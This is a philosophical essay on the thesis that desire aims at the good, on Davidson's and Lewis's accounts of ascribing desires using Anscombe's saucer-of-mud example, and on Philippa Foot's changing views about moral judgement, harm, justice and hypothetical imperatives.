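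A different account of desire lies behind this. Someone who believes that the window is open treats that thought as true, while someone who wants the window open treats it as something to bring about. Velleman argues that philosophers have mistaken "to be brought about", which describes how a person who wants something treats the thought of it, for "good", which evaluates the thing wanted. On his account, desire aims at what we can attain, and we can want something without any view on whether attaining it would be worthwhile. He adds that small children want things long before they have any idea that a thing can be worth wanting.

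If Velleman is right about aims, the guise of the good is false, but his example of Satan supports that conclusion less than it seems to. Suppose we ask this Satan what he sees in evil, and he says only that it is evil. If he adds that nothing about its being evil appeals to him, he is in the same position as the man with the saucer of mud. If we still feel that we understand him, we have probably supplied a motive. Midgley calls Satan's motives familiar and finds violent hatred at their centre.

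That familiarity does count against the guise of the good. Anybody who has hated someone knows what it is like to want him to suffer, and can understand that want without thinking that the hater sees some good in the suffering. Hatred differs from a mere cause, such as an upbringing, because through it we also understand how the enemy looks to the person who hates him. So we can understand a want through an emotion we share. No such emotion comes to mind for wanting mud. Anscombe may therefore have been wrong about Satan and the man who smashed the ship, but right that "I just want it" leaves us with nothing to understand.

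In *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), Kieran Setiya objects that a person can act for a reason, and know that he is doing so, without thinking that the reason counts in favour of what he does. For example, a man might stay up until three arguing online because a stranger has insulted his home town, while believing that the insult is no reason at all to lose a night's sleep. On Setiya's view, he can still answer Anscombe's question "why?" correctly by citing the insult, since the question requires only that the insult explain his conduct and that he know it does.

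Defenders can fairly suspect that the man sees some good in putting the stranger right. But Setiya has another argument, which doesn't depend on what this man thinks. As Boswell reports in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, Setiya denies that seeing an action as good is enough to make it intelligible. If the man who wants the mud says that having it would be good but can't say how, we still don't understand why he wants it. Anscombe would agree, since she asks him to name one of the many forms of good, not just to call the mud good. But once he says that the mud is cool and soft on his hands, we understand him, and it is unclear that he must also think that this is good.

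Bernard Williams had a related doubt. According to Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams thought it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting or pursuing something to thinking of it as good. Part of his case comes from personal ends. A gardener may badly want her own sweet peas to win the village prize without supposing that it would be a good thing if they won. Somebody's sweet peas will win, and she wants the winning ones to be hers. A defender of the guise of the good can reply that she must at least think winning would be good for her. She may well think so, but she could also want to win without having considered whether it would be good for her.

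### Appearances and normal cases

Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), defends the thesis without exceptions by weakening what it requires of the person who wants. He says that a desire is an appearance of the good. An intention is a verdict about what to do, and it relates to desire as belief relates to how things look. A straight stick looks bent in water even to people who know it is straight. In the same way, revenge can look good to someone who judges that there is nothing to be said for it. The man who is still typing at three may be sincere when he says that the insult is no reason, even though it still looks like one to him.

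The comparison also helps with Velleman's children. A ball can look red to a child who has not learnt the word and couldn't explain what a colour is, and perhaps a biscuit can look good to her in the same way. Satan is a harder case. Tenenbaum can insist that evil must look good in some way even to him, but if the only evidence for this is that Satan wants it, "looks good" means no more than "is wanted". Orsi warns that the thesis becomes trivial if seeing a thing as good just is desiring it, and the desire is the more basic of the two.

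Tenenbaum answers that desire can be assessed in a way that Velleman's account leaves out. He holds that good is the "formal end" of desire, as truth is the formal end of belief, so a desire can mislead us, as a straight stick does when it looks bent in water. If he is right, Hume was wrong to say that passions represent nothing and cannot conflict with the truth. But this would not by itself refute the Humean view, because we would still need to know which final ends only look good. Knowing that desire aims at the good does not settle that, just as knowing that belief aims at truth does not show which beliefs are true.

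The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz concedes more. He confines the thesis to things that people do for reasons. Like Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin, he also treats it as an account of the normal case, since some truths about what a thing is allow for exceptions. It is in the nature of birds to lay eggs, for example, though males do not. Similarly, wanting might essentially involve seeing some good, even though enraged and despairing people sometimes want without doing so. We would understand their actions only by comparison with those of people who do see a point in what they do. Raz, Tenenbaum, Boyle and Lavin all defend versions of the thesis in *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, a 2010 collection in which Setiya argues against it.

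Because Raz's thesis is about the normal case, it survives most of the counterexamples, but it is also weaker when applied to any particular person. If the father who smashed the ship can be an exception, so can the man who says he wants mud. Anscombe said that the man's words made no sense, while Raz's version gives us only good reason to be surprised and to look harder for what the man sees in the mud.

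### Wants and the people who ascribe them

Davidson reached a limit on wanting by a different route, asking how we could find out what a person wants. We never observe a want by itself. If a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out, she may want to stay dry and think it will rain, or she may want to get soaked and think that umbrellas bring on rain. Either pairing explains what she did, and if we attribute odd enough beliefs to people, we can match any behaviour to any desire. In practice we choose the first because we presume that she is broadly like us.

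Davidson argued that we cannot treat this presumption as a courtesy to be dropped when we want to be rigorous. In "Mental Events" (1970) he says we look for an interpretation that makes a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by our own standards. We can find mistakes and follies in her, but only if much of what she thinks and does makes sense. If we supposed she was wrong about nearly everything to do with umbrellas, we would lose our grounds for thinking her beliefs were about umbrellas.

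The American philosopher David Lewis developed the idea in more detail. He held that the words "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from folk psychology, the largely unspoken theory we use to explain and predict what people do. Beliefs and desires are whatever inner states come close enough to making that theory true. According to this theory, people are at least somewhat rational, so a creature whose states made no sense at all would not have beliefs and desires. Lewis did not take this to mean that people are ideally rational. He pointed out that folk psychology allows for muddle and wishful thinking, because the people who use it are familiar with both.

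In *Radical Misinterpretation*, a defence of Lewis, Elliott explains that two sorts of principle settle what somebody wants. The more important are principles of fit. An interpretation assigns a person probabilities, for how likely he thinks various things are, and utilities, for how much he values them. It fits if, whatever evidence he met, he would do what has the highest expected utility for him. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

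Lewis saw that far too many interpretations fit a person's behaviour. Imagine a man who walks to the river every morning and comes back with a saucer of mud. On one interpretation, he values having mud for its own sake at 10 on some scale, and staying in bed at 5. On another, he puts no value on mud, but thinks there is an even chance that fetching it pleases an invisible spirit, and values pleasing the spirit at 20. An even chance of 20 amounts to 10, so on either interpretation he prefers the walk to staying in bed, and he goes to the river. If nothing he could ever observe bears on whether the spirit is pleased, watching him cannot tell us which interpretation is right.

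Lewis adds principles of humanity to choose between such rival interpretations. They favour the interpretation that gives a person attitudes we would consider reasonable for someone who has lived his life. If the man's grandmother told him about the spirit when he was four, the second interpretation is clearly better, because we can see how he came by his belief even though we would not share it.

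### Lewis's use of the mud

Lewis (1994), *Reduction of Mind*, uses Anscombe's example of the saucer of mud and cites the pages of *Intention* where it appears. Lewis says that folk psychology sets "presumptive limits" to the basic desires a person can have or lack. He quotes the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes, but adds that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

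Lewis has changed the example, though. Anscombe's man fails because he has nothing to say about the mud. If he said it was delightful, she would understand him as wanting it, even for its own sake. Lewis's "bedrock" craving is a final desire, which does not rest even on a desire for pleasure. It is unclear from this one sentence what Lewis would make of a man who wanted mud for its own sake because it was delightful. Lewis may have meant to exclude only a craving with nothing attractive behind it, in which case he and Anscombe agree about the man.

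They also disagree about how firm the limit is. Anscombe says that to speak of wanting something under no description at all deprives the word "want" of sense. Lewis uses an equally strong word, "unintelligible", but he also calls the limits presumptive, and a presumption can give way to evidence. Elliott reads the principles of humanity as defeasible, and says that they serve mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Lewis treats an odd intention in arithmetic similarly. He imagines a rule that agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number gets too big. We should not suppose that an ordinary person doing sums intends to follow it, but Lewis says that someone could, perhaps to tease philosophers, though she would have to go out of her way to do so.

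On this reading, the presumption allows us to ascribe a basic desire for mud, but only as a last resort. If nobody the man at the river has met ever spoke of a spirit, both interpretations become strange, one because of what he wants and the other because of what he believes. Lewis thinks that folk psychology sets presumptive limits on belief as well, since some hypotheses are too far-fetched to ascribe to a person without evidence that he had reason to take them seriously. He doesn't say how to weigh strangeness in a belief against strangeness in a desire. A basic desire for mud could easily turn out to be the less extravagant thing to ascribe.

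Lewis's 1983 postscripts to "Radical Interpretation" suggest another way to allow for strange desires. A pocket calculator stores a number by going into a certain state. If a faulty calculator is in that state but the state lacks its usual effects, we still say that the number is in its memory, because that is what the state is in calculators of that model. Lewis thinks that a man might similarly desire fame even though the best interpretation of him alone would not include that desire, because he is in the state that counts as desiring fame in human beings generally. Perhaps someone could crave mud in this way while doing nothing that made the craving plausible. Lewis adds that such mismatches must be exceptional, since effects that a state hardly ever had would not be its usual effects.

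A sceptic may object that this argument concerns what we could justifiably say about the man, and that he might want the mud regardless. Lewis rejects the contrast. He is a realist about systems of belief and desire, which he takes to be inner states that cause what people do. But he holds that an inner state counts as a desire for one thing rather than another only because that interpretation makes the best sense of the behaviour the state tends to cause, so no hidden label in the brain could make the best interpretation wrong. Someone who believes in such labels will find the argument from interpretation much less persuasive, and will take it to show how hard mud-lovers would be to identify.

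Even if we accept the argument, it gives us no reason to think that an odd desire is a mistake. Lewis admits that he stretches the word "rationality" to cover a lot, and the part of it that counts against a desire for mud is a presumption that other people care about roughly what we would care about in their place. If the man at the river is an exception, he differs from us only in wanting mud. Hume could have agreed with all of this, and would have called the rarity of such people a discovery about human nature.

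## Foot on moral beliefs, injury and interest, 1958–1961

Anscombe set a limit on what we can understand as a want, but left the question of which wants are worth having to ethics, where Foot began. Most moral philosophers at Oxford then believed that a person's moral views, like Hume's passions, could not conflict with any fact. In a 2002 interview with the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, Foot said that the news of the concentration camps had convinced her that morality could not be subjective in the way that likes and dislikes are. Hursthouse adds, in a memoir of Foot, that Foot's former tutor Donald MacKinnon, a Kantian and a religious believer who cared about the reality of evil, had taught her to think in a very different style from that of the philosophers around her.

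### Arguments that may always break down

Foot's targets were A. J. Ayer, C. L. Stevenson and R. M. Hare. Ayer held in 1936 that someone who says "stealing is wrong" is expressing a feeling and says nothing that could be true or false. He added that a man who feels differently about stealing cannot, strictly speaking, contradict the speaker (quoted in *Conventional Morality*, Woodhouse's 1971 thesis on Foot's dispute with Hare).

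The American philosopher Stevenson accepted that people give reasons for their moral views, but he thought these reasons work by causing changes in attitude. If I tell you that the hunt leaves fox cubs to starve, and you turn against hunting, I have changed your attitude by changing your beliefs. On Stevenson's view, you make no mistake if you believe me but don't care about the cubs.

Hare, who taught at Oxford, wanted moral argument to be more rational than that, and analysed it as ordinary deduction. "This is stealing" supports "this is wrong" once we add the principle that stealing is wrong. Any defence of that principle relies on another, and eventually we reach one we have simply adopted. Hare thought that adopting a principle was serious, because we must then apply it to everybody, including ourselves, but that no fact could force anyone to adopt it.

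In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) points out that Stevenson's and Hare's theories protect a speaker well from criticism. He can bring whatever evidence he likes and dismiss whatever his opponent brings. Stevenson's speaker can dismiss evidence because it does not move him, and Hare's can dismiss it because it depends on a principle he rejects. Hare describes a man who listens to all of his opponent's arguments and then rejects the conclusion, and Foot asks how he can do this. Nobody would describe an argument about the shape of the earth that way, because we would expect the man to explain why ships sink below the horizon.

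Foot's opponents rely on the claim that facts alone never entail an evaluation. She grants, for the sake of argument, that all evaluations have some special feature, such as expressing an attitude or commending something, but replies that nobody has shown that an argument's premises must have this feature whenever its conclusion does.

Her counterexample is the word "rude". Calling a man rude criticises him, if only mildly, so the word is evaluative by her opponents' standards. On Foot's account, behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Sometimes this depends on convention, as when a man keeps his hat on in someone else's house, and sometimes it does not, as when he pushes someone out of the way. Suppose he agrees that he caused this kind of offence but denies that he was rude. We will ask him what would be rude. If he says "walking slowly up to a front door",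 and doesn't think this offends anybody, he is using the word without thinking anything rude. So he cannot accept the facts and deny the evaluation. Nor can he say that he accepts the facts but is still waiting to feel disapproval. Foot says we should act on good evidence when we get it, and not treat it like a pill and wait to see whether it works.

This proves less than Foot might have hoped. A girl whose aunt thinks it unladylike to whistle can learn exactly what her aunt applies the word to, and agree that whistling is on the list, but think none the worse of whistling. She won't use the word herself, except to imitate her aunt. Foot admits that a man could treat "rude" the same way if he rejected the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners. She also says that someone who won't accept that the recognised evidence in morality gives him any reason to act can leave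 the discussion and give up moral words altogether.

Hare had already criticised an argument of this kind in 1951, when he reviewed Stephen Toulmin's book on reason in ethics. According to the annotated *Bibliography (Hare)*, he complained that Toulmin had disguised a moral premise as a rule of inference, and that no appeal to usage could establish a moral judgement. He could say that the girl's aunt has done the same with "unladylike". In 1958 Foot had an argument about what people must accept to discuss morality, but not yet one about why anybody should care about the outcome.

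### Pride, danger and the man who clasps his hands

Foot (1959), in *Moral Beliefs*, looks for similar limits on feelings, which are harder to opt out of than etiquette. Hume is a useful opponent here because he had a detailed theory of pride. He thought pride was a simple, pleasant feeling which we all recognise but cannot define. To make us proud, a thing usually has to please us and be connected with us. A man is proud of his handsome house because he likes the look of it and it is his. Hume says that a beautiful fish in the ocean makes no one proud. He offers this as a discovery about what causes the feeling, so by his own principles the fish might have made everyone who saw it proud.

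Foot largely agrees with Hume about what people are proud of. She thinks we can only be proud of something we see as in some way our own, and as some sort of achievement or advantage. But she takes these to be conditions of being proud at all, which we do not need experience to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who thinks he has won the prize for the best pumpkin, then finds out that another pumpkin won. He may still feel a glow, but he can't be proud of having won. Similarly, a man can't be proud of having laid one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless the background is special. If he is recovering from a stroke, for example, it might be a great achievement.

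The object of pride has to be our own only in a loose sense. Fischer, in *Being Proud and Feeling Proud*, notes that people commonly think pride is a fitting response to one's family and country as well as to one's achievements. A woman can be proud of a great-grandfather who crossed the Andes, although she did nothing to help him. Foot allows for this because people identify with their ancestors and even with their neighbours.

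A follower of Hume may answer that Foot has only told us how to use the word "pride". If someone glows when he looks at a fish, we can agree not to call it pride, but the feeling will be the same. But proud people also boast, want others to know, and are hurt when somebody belittles what they have done. It is hard to see how someone could do or feel any of this about a fish he had never caught, bred or even discovered. Without these responses, only a pleasant sensation is left, and Hume has given us no good reason to think that this sensation is what we mean by pride.

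Foot makes the same point about danger. We use the word "dangerous" to warn people, but Foot argues that a speaker can't apply it to whatever he feels like warning people about. She says we can only warn people about something that we think threatens some evil, and that danger requires a serious evil, such as injury or death. Midgley, in *Is Moral a Dirty Word* (1972), mentions warning people against breathing as something that makes no sense, though it would make sense if the room were full of gas.

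Foot then applies this to moral goodness. Suppose a man thinks it is everyone's duty to clasp their hands three times in an hour. He does it punctually, praises people who remember, and tells off people who forget. He meets all of Hare's conditions for holding a moral principle. Foot thinks we would still have no grounds for calling this a moral view rather than some sort of game. The man would have to connect hand-clasping with human good or harm. He might believe that people who let their hands lie idle lose their fingers, in which case his moral view is ordinary, though it rests on a crazy medical theory. Or he might belong to a persecuted sect whose members clasp their hands to keep faith with friends in prison. Foot says that without some background like this, it is logically impossible to regard the practice as morally good.

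This limit is stricter than Anscombe's. If the man told Anscombe that he found clasping his hands soothing, she would understand why he wanted to do it, but that would not help us understand why he thinks the rest of us have a duty to do it.

Foot had already made the point in 1958 with sillier rules. She imagined people who forbid anyone to run round trees left-handed, or to look at hedgehogs by moonlight, and said that if they admit the rules are completely pointless, they are not moral rules. She anticipates the complaint that she is just refusing to call other people's moral codes moral. She replies that she could be wrong about where the boundary lies, but that this would be a reason to look more carefully, not to conclude that there isn't one. For example, any account that failed to count Nietzsche as a moralist would have to be mistaken. He said that he wanted to increase suffering,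 but he connected it with strength and individuality, which we can see as good things, rather than giving no reason or recommending it because it puts lines on people's faces.

Foot is right about Nietzsche, but if strength and individuality are enough to count as human good, then human good and harm is a very broad category. It may also be too narrow in one respect. A man who thinks it would be terribly wrong to poison a coral reef that no human will ever visit seems to have a moral view, whether or not he is right. Midgley suggests, following Foot, that the word "moral" marks a certain sort of seriousness, which would include the man's view about the reef and still exclude the hedgehog example.

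Foot returned to Hume in "Hume on Moral Judgement" (1963), where she objects that he makes the same mistake about moral approval as about pride, treating it as a special feeling that certain characters happen to arouse in us. On that view, somebody could have the feeling about people with an even number of hairs on their heads, and we would have to say that he thought them virtuous. Hare's theory relies on what the hand-clasper prescribes, and Hume's on what he feels, but Foot thinks neither is enough to give him a moral view.

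### Who decides what counts as harm?

Hare replied to the hand-clasping case by distinguishing the meaning of a word like "good" from the criteria for applying it. Part of the meaning of "good" is that we use it to commend things. The criteria are the features we commend them for, and these vary. So Hare could say that the hand-clasper means what everyone else means by "good" but has very strange criteria, and that he baffles us because real people are not like that, just as someone who liked to eat coal would baffle us. As Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3, Prescriptivism* explains, Hare thought that human needs, and the way our species evolved, limit the criteria people have. Foot did not accept the distinction between meaning and criteria.

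She argues against it in "Goodness and Choice" (1961). Part of the background is a grammatical distinction that Peter Geach drew in "Good and Evil" (1956) between adjectives like "red" and adjectives like "good". A red car is red and is a car. But we cannot split up "a good burglar" in this way, because we need to know that we are talking about burglars before we can know what being good amounts to. Foot argues that what makes something a good knife likewise depends on what knives are for, and is not up to the person choosing one. Someone who always picks blunt knives because he likes their handles is choosing bad knives, not adopting new criteria for good ones. I can also tell you that a knife is a good one without wanting it or recommending that you buy it.

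This is a serious problem for Hare if he thinks that choosing explains what "good" means. It is less clear what follows about people. We know what knives are for because we make them, but it is not obvious that a human being is for anything. And a man who never cuts anything has no reason to want a good knife, so even if we could say what a good man is, we would still have to show that anyone has reason to be one.

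D. Z. Phillips and H. O. Mounce raised a different objection in "On Morality's Having a Point" (1965). They agree that hand-clasping needs a background before we can see it as a moral matter, but they deny that the background has to be an independent idea of human good and harm. They say that people with different moral views disagree about what is good and harmful. They imagine a scientific rationalist arguing about birth control with a Roman Catholic housewife. He talks about the harm of having too many children, while she thinks it is an honour to bring a child into the world and that the will of God matters more than anything he has mentioned. She can agree with all his medical facts and still not accept that she would be better off with a smaller family. If so, neither of them can settle the argument by appealing to harm.

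Foot already had part of an answer to this. In 1958 she discussed Hare's example of a man who thinks torture is permissible. She argued that if he says pain is good for people in the long run, he has to show us the benefits, and he cannot decide for himself what counts as one. In "Moral Beliefs", she imagines a man who says he has been harmed because somebody took a bucket of water out of the sea. We might understand him if he believed that sea spirits would punish him for it, but then the harm would be the punishment. Phillips and Mounce do not show that anything can count as harm, because we easily understand what both the rationalist and the housewife are worried about.

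These two may also disagree less about harm than it first appears. The housewife may accept that exhaustion and illness are bad for her but think that something else matters more, or believe in a God the rationalist does not. Foot never promised that such arguments would end in agreement. She says in 1958 that moral arguments break down more often than philosophers think, since much depends on experience and imagination, and one person often cannot see what another is getting at.

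Phillips and Mounce are still right that if we count bearing a child as a human good because the housewife's religion honours it, we can't then use human good to decide whether her religion is right. To judge the religion, Foot needs some harms that we can all recognise whatever our moral views, and her best example is physical injury.

### Why anyone has reason to avoid injury

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the injuries Foot has in mind stop some part of the body from functioning properly or cause lasting pain. A haircut or a suntan changes the body without injuring it. We find out whether someone has injured his hand by seeing whether he can still grip and lift things with it, which is a matter of fact. Yet if I tell you that a machine will injure your hand, I have given you a reason to keep your hand out of it.

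The theories Foot was attacking held that a factual description guides action only if the person who hears it has the right attitude. On that view, it needs explaining why anyone who hears that something will injure him has a reason to avoid it. Foot's explanation is that people need their hands and eyes for almost anything they might want to do. Pianists and pickpockets both need their fingers, and even Rawls's grass-counter needs eyes to count and legs to reach the next lawn. So if a man wants anything, he has reason to want the proper use of his limbs.

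Even a very rich man whose servants carry him about and turn the pages of his book has a reason not to lose the use of his hands. His servants could leave, his house could catch fire, and he can't be sure that he will never want to do something for himself. Foot needs to claim only that he has this reason, not that he will suffer if he loses the use of his hands.

People sometimes welcome an injury. A young man about to be conscripted might shoot off a toe to stay out of the army, and if the war is bad enough, he might be right to do it. Foot can agree that he has more reason to shoot than not to, but he still has a reason to keep his toe. That reason would be clear if a friendly doctor offered to certify that he had already lost the toe, because he would be mad to refuse the certificate and shoot off the toe anyway. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Foot's position, injuries can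 bring advantages, but we would avoid the injury if we could get the advantage without it.

Religious cases are more difficult. St Paul writes that he had a "thorn in the flesh", usually taken to be some bodily affliction, and that he asked God three times to remove it. Later he became glad of his weaknesses, because God's power showed itself through them. Foot could point out that he did ask. But if he came to think that being weak was part of his faith, he might have refused an offer of the same faith without the affliction. People who want a surgeon to remove a healthy leg are another problem for her. Many say that the leg has never felt like part of them, so they want relief. If one of them refused a pill that would make the leg feel like his own, Foot would have to call him irrational, and it is not obvious that pointing out the uses of legs would show this.

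### From moral judgement to reasons

With the injury argument, Foot moves from a limit on what can count as a moral judgement to a limit on what there is reason to want. The two limits concern different people's injuries. Harm to anyone counts in moral discussion, and Foot says in 1958 that a man who counts only harm to himself has put himself outside it. But the injury argument shows only that he has reason to avoid harm to himself. I need my own hands, not yours, for nearly everything I do. To get from injury to morality, Foot therefore needs the further premise that the virtues benefit the person who has them.

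Hume's followers could accept this argument, because someone who holds a desire-based theory of reasons will agree that I have reason to look after my hands if I need them for whatever else I want. The argument does not show that a final desire can be irrational because of its object.

Hume's chain of questions stops at the man's hatred of pain. Foot remarks that it might just as well have ended with boredom, since being ill is often boring and nobody has to explain why he does not want to be bored, or why he wants to do things that interest him. She also mentions loneliness, discomfort and some kinds of incapacity. In general, she says, we give someone a reason for acting by showing him the way to something he wants, but asking why he wants it makes sense for some wants and not for others.

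Foot's list is longer than Hume's, and it includes things that are not feelings, such as incapacity. A man who has lost the use of his legs is incapacitated even while he is asleep. More importantly, she does not think that each of us decides what goes on the list. If I say I am avoiding a party because I would be bored, you will not ask what is wrong with being bored, but you will ask what is wrong with an odd number of guests if I give that as my reason.

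Hume could accept the longer list and still disagree about why the questions stop. He would say they stop at boredom and loneliness because all human beings dislike them. If a man wanted to be lonely and bored, and didn't think it would improve his character or anything else, Hume would call him unusual, while Foot would say he had no good reason for what he was doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, her early view was that we all have reason to do what is in our interests, whatever we happen to want. On that reading she did reject the Humean view in 1959, at least about self-interest. But she offers little argument for this beyond the fact that we do not ask people why they look after themselves.

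Foot thought that someone who is told that an act would be unjust can sensibly ask why that matters to him, as he could not if he were told that it would leave him lonely and in pain. Many philosophers would have disagreed and said that "because it's unjust" is a sufficient answer. Because Foot accepted the question, she had to show that justice is connected with something that everybody has reason to want.

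### Thrasymachus and the tight corner

Foot's opponent is now Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic*, who says that injustice benefits people more than justice does. Foot takes him to mean that people strong enough to get away with injustice have reason to live unjustly. If he is right, she thinks, it is a fraud to recommend justice as a virtue.

Most virtues other than justice are easier to defend. In her interview with Voorhoeve, Foot summarizes her early view that temperance, courage and wisdom are to our advantage whatever we want. A burglar, for instance, needs courage and ought not to drink on the job. Justice seems different because it mostly benefits other people.

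Foot's answer starts from the fact that we have to live with other people. They can help us or get in our way, so we all do better if we treat each other with respect and keep our promises. Thrasymachus could agree, but say that it is best of all to only pretend to keep one's promises while everyone else keeps theirs. Foot doubts that anyone could manage this, and thinks that it would take enormous vigilance. The unjust man would have to be on his guard against any friends who knew what he was really like, and if he told nobody, he could never relax in case he gave himself away. She admits that it would be different if we could handle people like household objects, or beat them into obedience like donkeys.

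Some people have been unjust and still enjoyed all the friendship and trust that Foot says the unjust man must do without. A slave-owner in a society of slave-owners does not have to hide what he does to his slaves, and his neighbours will think well of him if he is scrupulously fair to them. Foot could say that he is always at risk of a revolt, and he probably is. But this makes his reason to be just depend on how dangerous his slaves are, whereas he needs his hands however peaceful his slaves are. This seems to me the most damaging objection to Foot's comparison between justice and healthy limbs, because the slave-owner does not have to be unusually clever.

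Another objection concerns what Foot's critics call the tight corner. A man is accused of a crime he did not commit, and he can save his life by getting another innocent man convicted. If he is just, he will refuse and die. How can it have been in his interest to be just? Foot replies that we go wrong if we look at a just act by itself. The man had reason to become a just person, and it was his bad luck that this ended in disaster. Someone who is ready to be unjust whenever the stakes are high enough is not just, so the man could not have been just and still been ready to save himself this way.

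Foot is asking whether we have reason to be just, and a person can have a reason to acquire a virtue without thinking about that reason every time he acts. A man might marry partly because he was lonely, but he would be a poor husband if he stayed with his wife only for as long as she kept him company. Foot's argument is easily mistaken for the view that good people are good because it benefits them. Woodhouse once read her as saying that people submit to justice only so far as it benefits them in the long run, and compared her with Thomas Hobbes, who derived society from a bargain among frightened men. He refers readers to Phillips's article "Does It Pay to Be Good?", but says that he has since given up this interpretation, and he was right to give it up.

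The reply still has a gap, because we can have good reason to become a certain kind of person without having good reason to do everything such a person does. Suppose I live on a cliff and sleepwalk, and a hypnotist offers to give me a terror of heights. I would be wise to accept. But if the terror later stops me from crossing a safe bridge to escape a fire, it doesn't follow that I had good reason to stay. Likewise, the man in the tight corner might say that his justice was worth having until today, but that he has no good reason to act justly now.

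Foot later gave the tight corner as a reason for withdrawing the claim that virtue must pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* report an objection by Gavin Lawrence, who points out that she knew all along that justice can be costly, and had defended it by what it does for us generally rather than in every case. She never explained why that sort of defence would not work. It might fail against Hume's sensible knave, who cheats only when it is safe and profitable, and so gets nearly all the benefits of honesty without the constant vigilance of a ruthless fraud. To answer him, Foot would have had to show that this policy was worse for him than justice, and her argument about vigilance works best against people who cheat much more often than he does.

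## Foot's desire-based account of moral reasons, 1972–1978

By the early 1970s Foot had stopped trying to prove that Hume's knave would be better off honest. In 1959 she had assumed that justice could not be a virtue unless everybody had reason to be just, so she had to show that everyone benefits from being just. She drops that assumption in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), where she says that a man who doesn't care about other people may have no reason to treat them justly, and that people who do care need not be alarmed by this.

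### Kant's two kinds of imperative

The title refers to a distinction drawn by the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. He uses "imperative" to mean, roughly, a statement that somebody ought to do something, or that it would be good to do it. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something the person wants or might want. For example, if you want your coffee hot, you should warm the jug. A categorical imperative presents an action as necessary in itself, whatever the person wants.

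Kant treats advice about our own happiness as hypothetical because he thinks that everyone necessarily wants to be happy. Foot also classes such advice as hypothetical, but does not commit herself to his reason. Her hypothetical imperatives therefore include both "you should, because you want this" and "you should, because it is in your interest". The second can apply when the first does not, since somebody may not want what is in his interest.

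Foot uses "want" broadly. Someone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the morning and work, even if the thought of being one doesn't appeal to her at that moment. Devotion to a family or a country also counts as wanting. So when Foot says moral reasons depend on what people want, she does not mean they depend on how people feel that day.

Most philosophers, including many who rejected the rest of Kant's ethics, agreed with him that moral judgements are categorical imperatives. Foot thought none of them had shown this.

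### The traveller and the club secretary

Suppose we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, because we believe he is going home. If we find out that he is going somewhere else, we take back what we said. We do not take back moral judgements in this way. If a man who is cheating his partner tells us that he needs the money and doesn't care about the partner, we still say that he should not cheat him. Foot agrees with Kant about this difference, and calls the first use of "should" hypothetical and the second non-hypothetical.

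But we also find the non-hypothetical "should" in places where nobody sees a categorical imperative. Foot imagines a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. When the secretary learns that the member is resigning tomorrow and cares nothing for his reputation in the club, he does not say that he was mistaken. Etiquette also requires us to answer a third-person invitation in the third person, and this rule applies even to someone who sensibly ignores it. We can accept that the rule applies to him and still doubt that he has any reason to follow it.

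Kant's followers must therefore mean something more when they call moral judgements categorical. Foot takes them to mean that moral considerations give everybody a reason to act. *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* (1971), an earlier version of the article, presents Kantians with a dilemma. Either we can create reasons by making up silly rules and stating them with a non-hypothetical "should", or this use of "should" does not guarantee a reason. If I start a society whose members must never look at hedgehogs by moonlight, I have surely not given you a reason to look away. But then we need an explanation of why "should" guarantees a reason in morality. People sometimes answer that moral considerations "just do" give reasons, but a devotee of etiquette could say the same about his rules.

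Foot compares morality with etiquette only on the question of whether someone must have a reason to follow a rule because it applies to him. Many readers have objected that morality is nothing like etiquette, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that critics often take Foot to be treating morality as a set of conventions. She never did. She still thought that facts about human life determine what morality is about, so a rule about clasping hands could not become a moral rule just because a society adopted it.

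Defenders of Kant also say that morality is inescapable, and Foot agrees that in one sense it is. A man can avoid being a bad husband by not marrying, or a bad carpenter by not taking up carpentry, but he cannot avoid being unjust by saying he does not care about justice. The same is true of being rude, so inescapability in this sense does not distinguish morality from etiquette.

Foot considers whether morality is inescapable because we simply have to do what it requires, and asks what "have to" means here. A man has to go along if strong men are dragging him, and someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or get worse. A nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted the job, though she could resign. Kant's followers don't mean any of these. Foot suspects that they are reporting a feeling that strict moral teaching leaves in us. People can feel as if they are falling without moving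 downwards, and we can feel bound to act morally without anything binding us. The comparison shows that we can't use the feeling as proof that morality binds us. It doesn't show that the feeling is misleading, since some people who feel they are falling really are.

### Villainy without inconsistency

Foot's amoralist agrees that what he is doing is wrong and does it anyway, because he sees no reason not to. She says that he "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because she defines an irrational action as one in which a man in some way defeats his own purposes, by doing what is likely to disadvantage him or frustrate his ends.

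Philosophers had tried to show that the amoralist contradicts himself. Some said that he breaks a rule he has accepted, but he has only agreed that the rule exists and that other people call breaking it immoral. Others said that he cannot consistently do to people what he would not want them to do to him. But a pickpocket who guards his own wallet can consistently want both to take other people's money and to keep his own.

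In reply to the 1971 version, the Kant scholar Lewis White Beck (1971) argued that logic is full of categorical imperatives, and that the analogy supports Kant. Suppose I believe that the library shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday. I ought then to conclude that it is shut today, even if I would much rather not. Foot could accept this and still ask where the amoralist's contradiction is, since I would contradict myself if I insisted that the library was open. But the example shows that a requirement can apply to people without depending on what they want. So Foot cannot just say that the amoralist has no desire to be moral, and also needs her claim about what irrationality is.

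Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, shows how much depends on that claim. A man who could call an ambulance for an injured stranger by pressing a button might have no reason not to. If morality gives him a reason to press it, then he is irrational if he walks on, because he acts against the only reason he has. Foot thinks that an act cannot be irrational merely because it is immoral, so she concludes that morality does not by itself give him a reason. Hooker accepts that the argument is valid, but he thinks we should say instead that the man is irrational.

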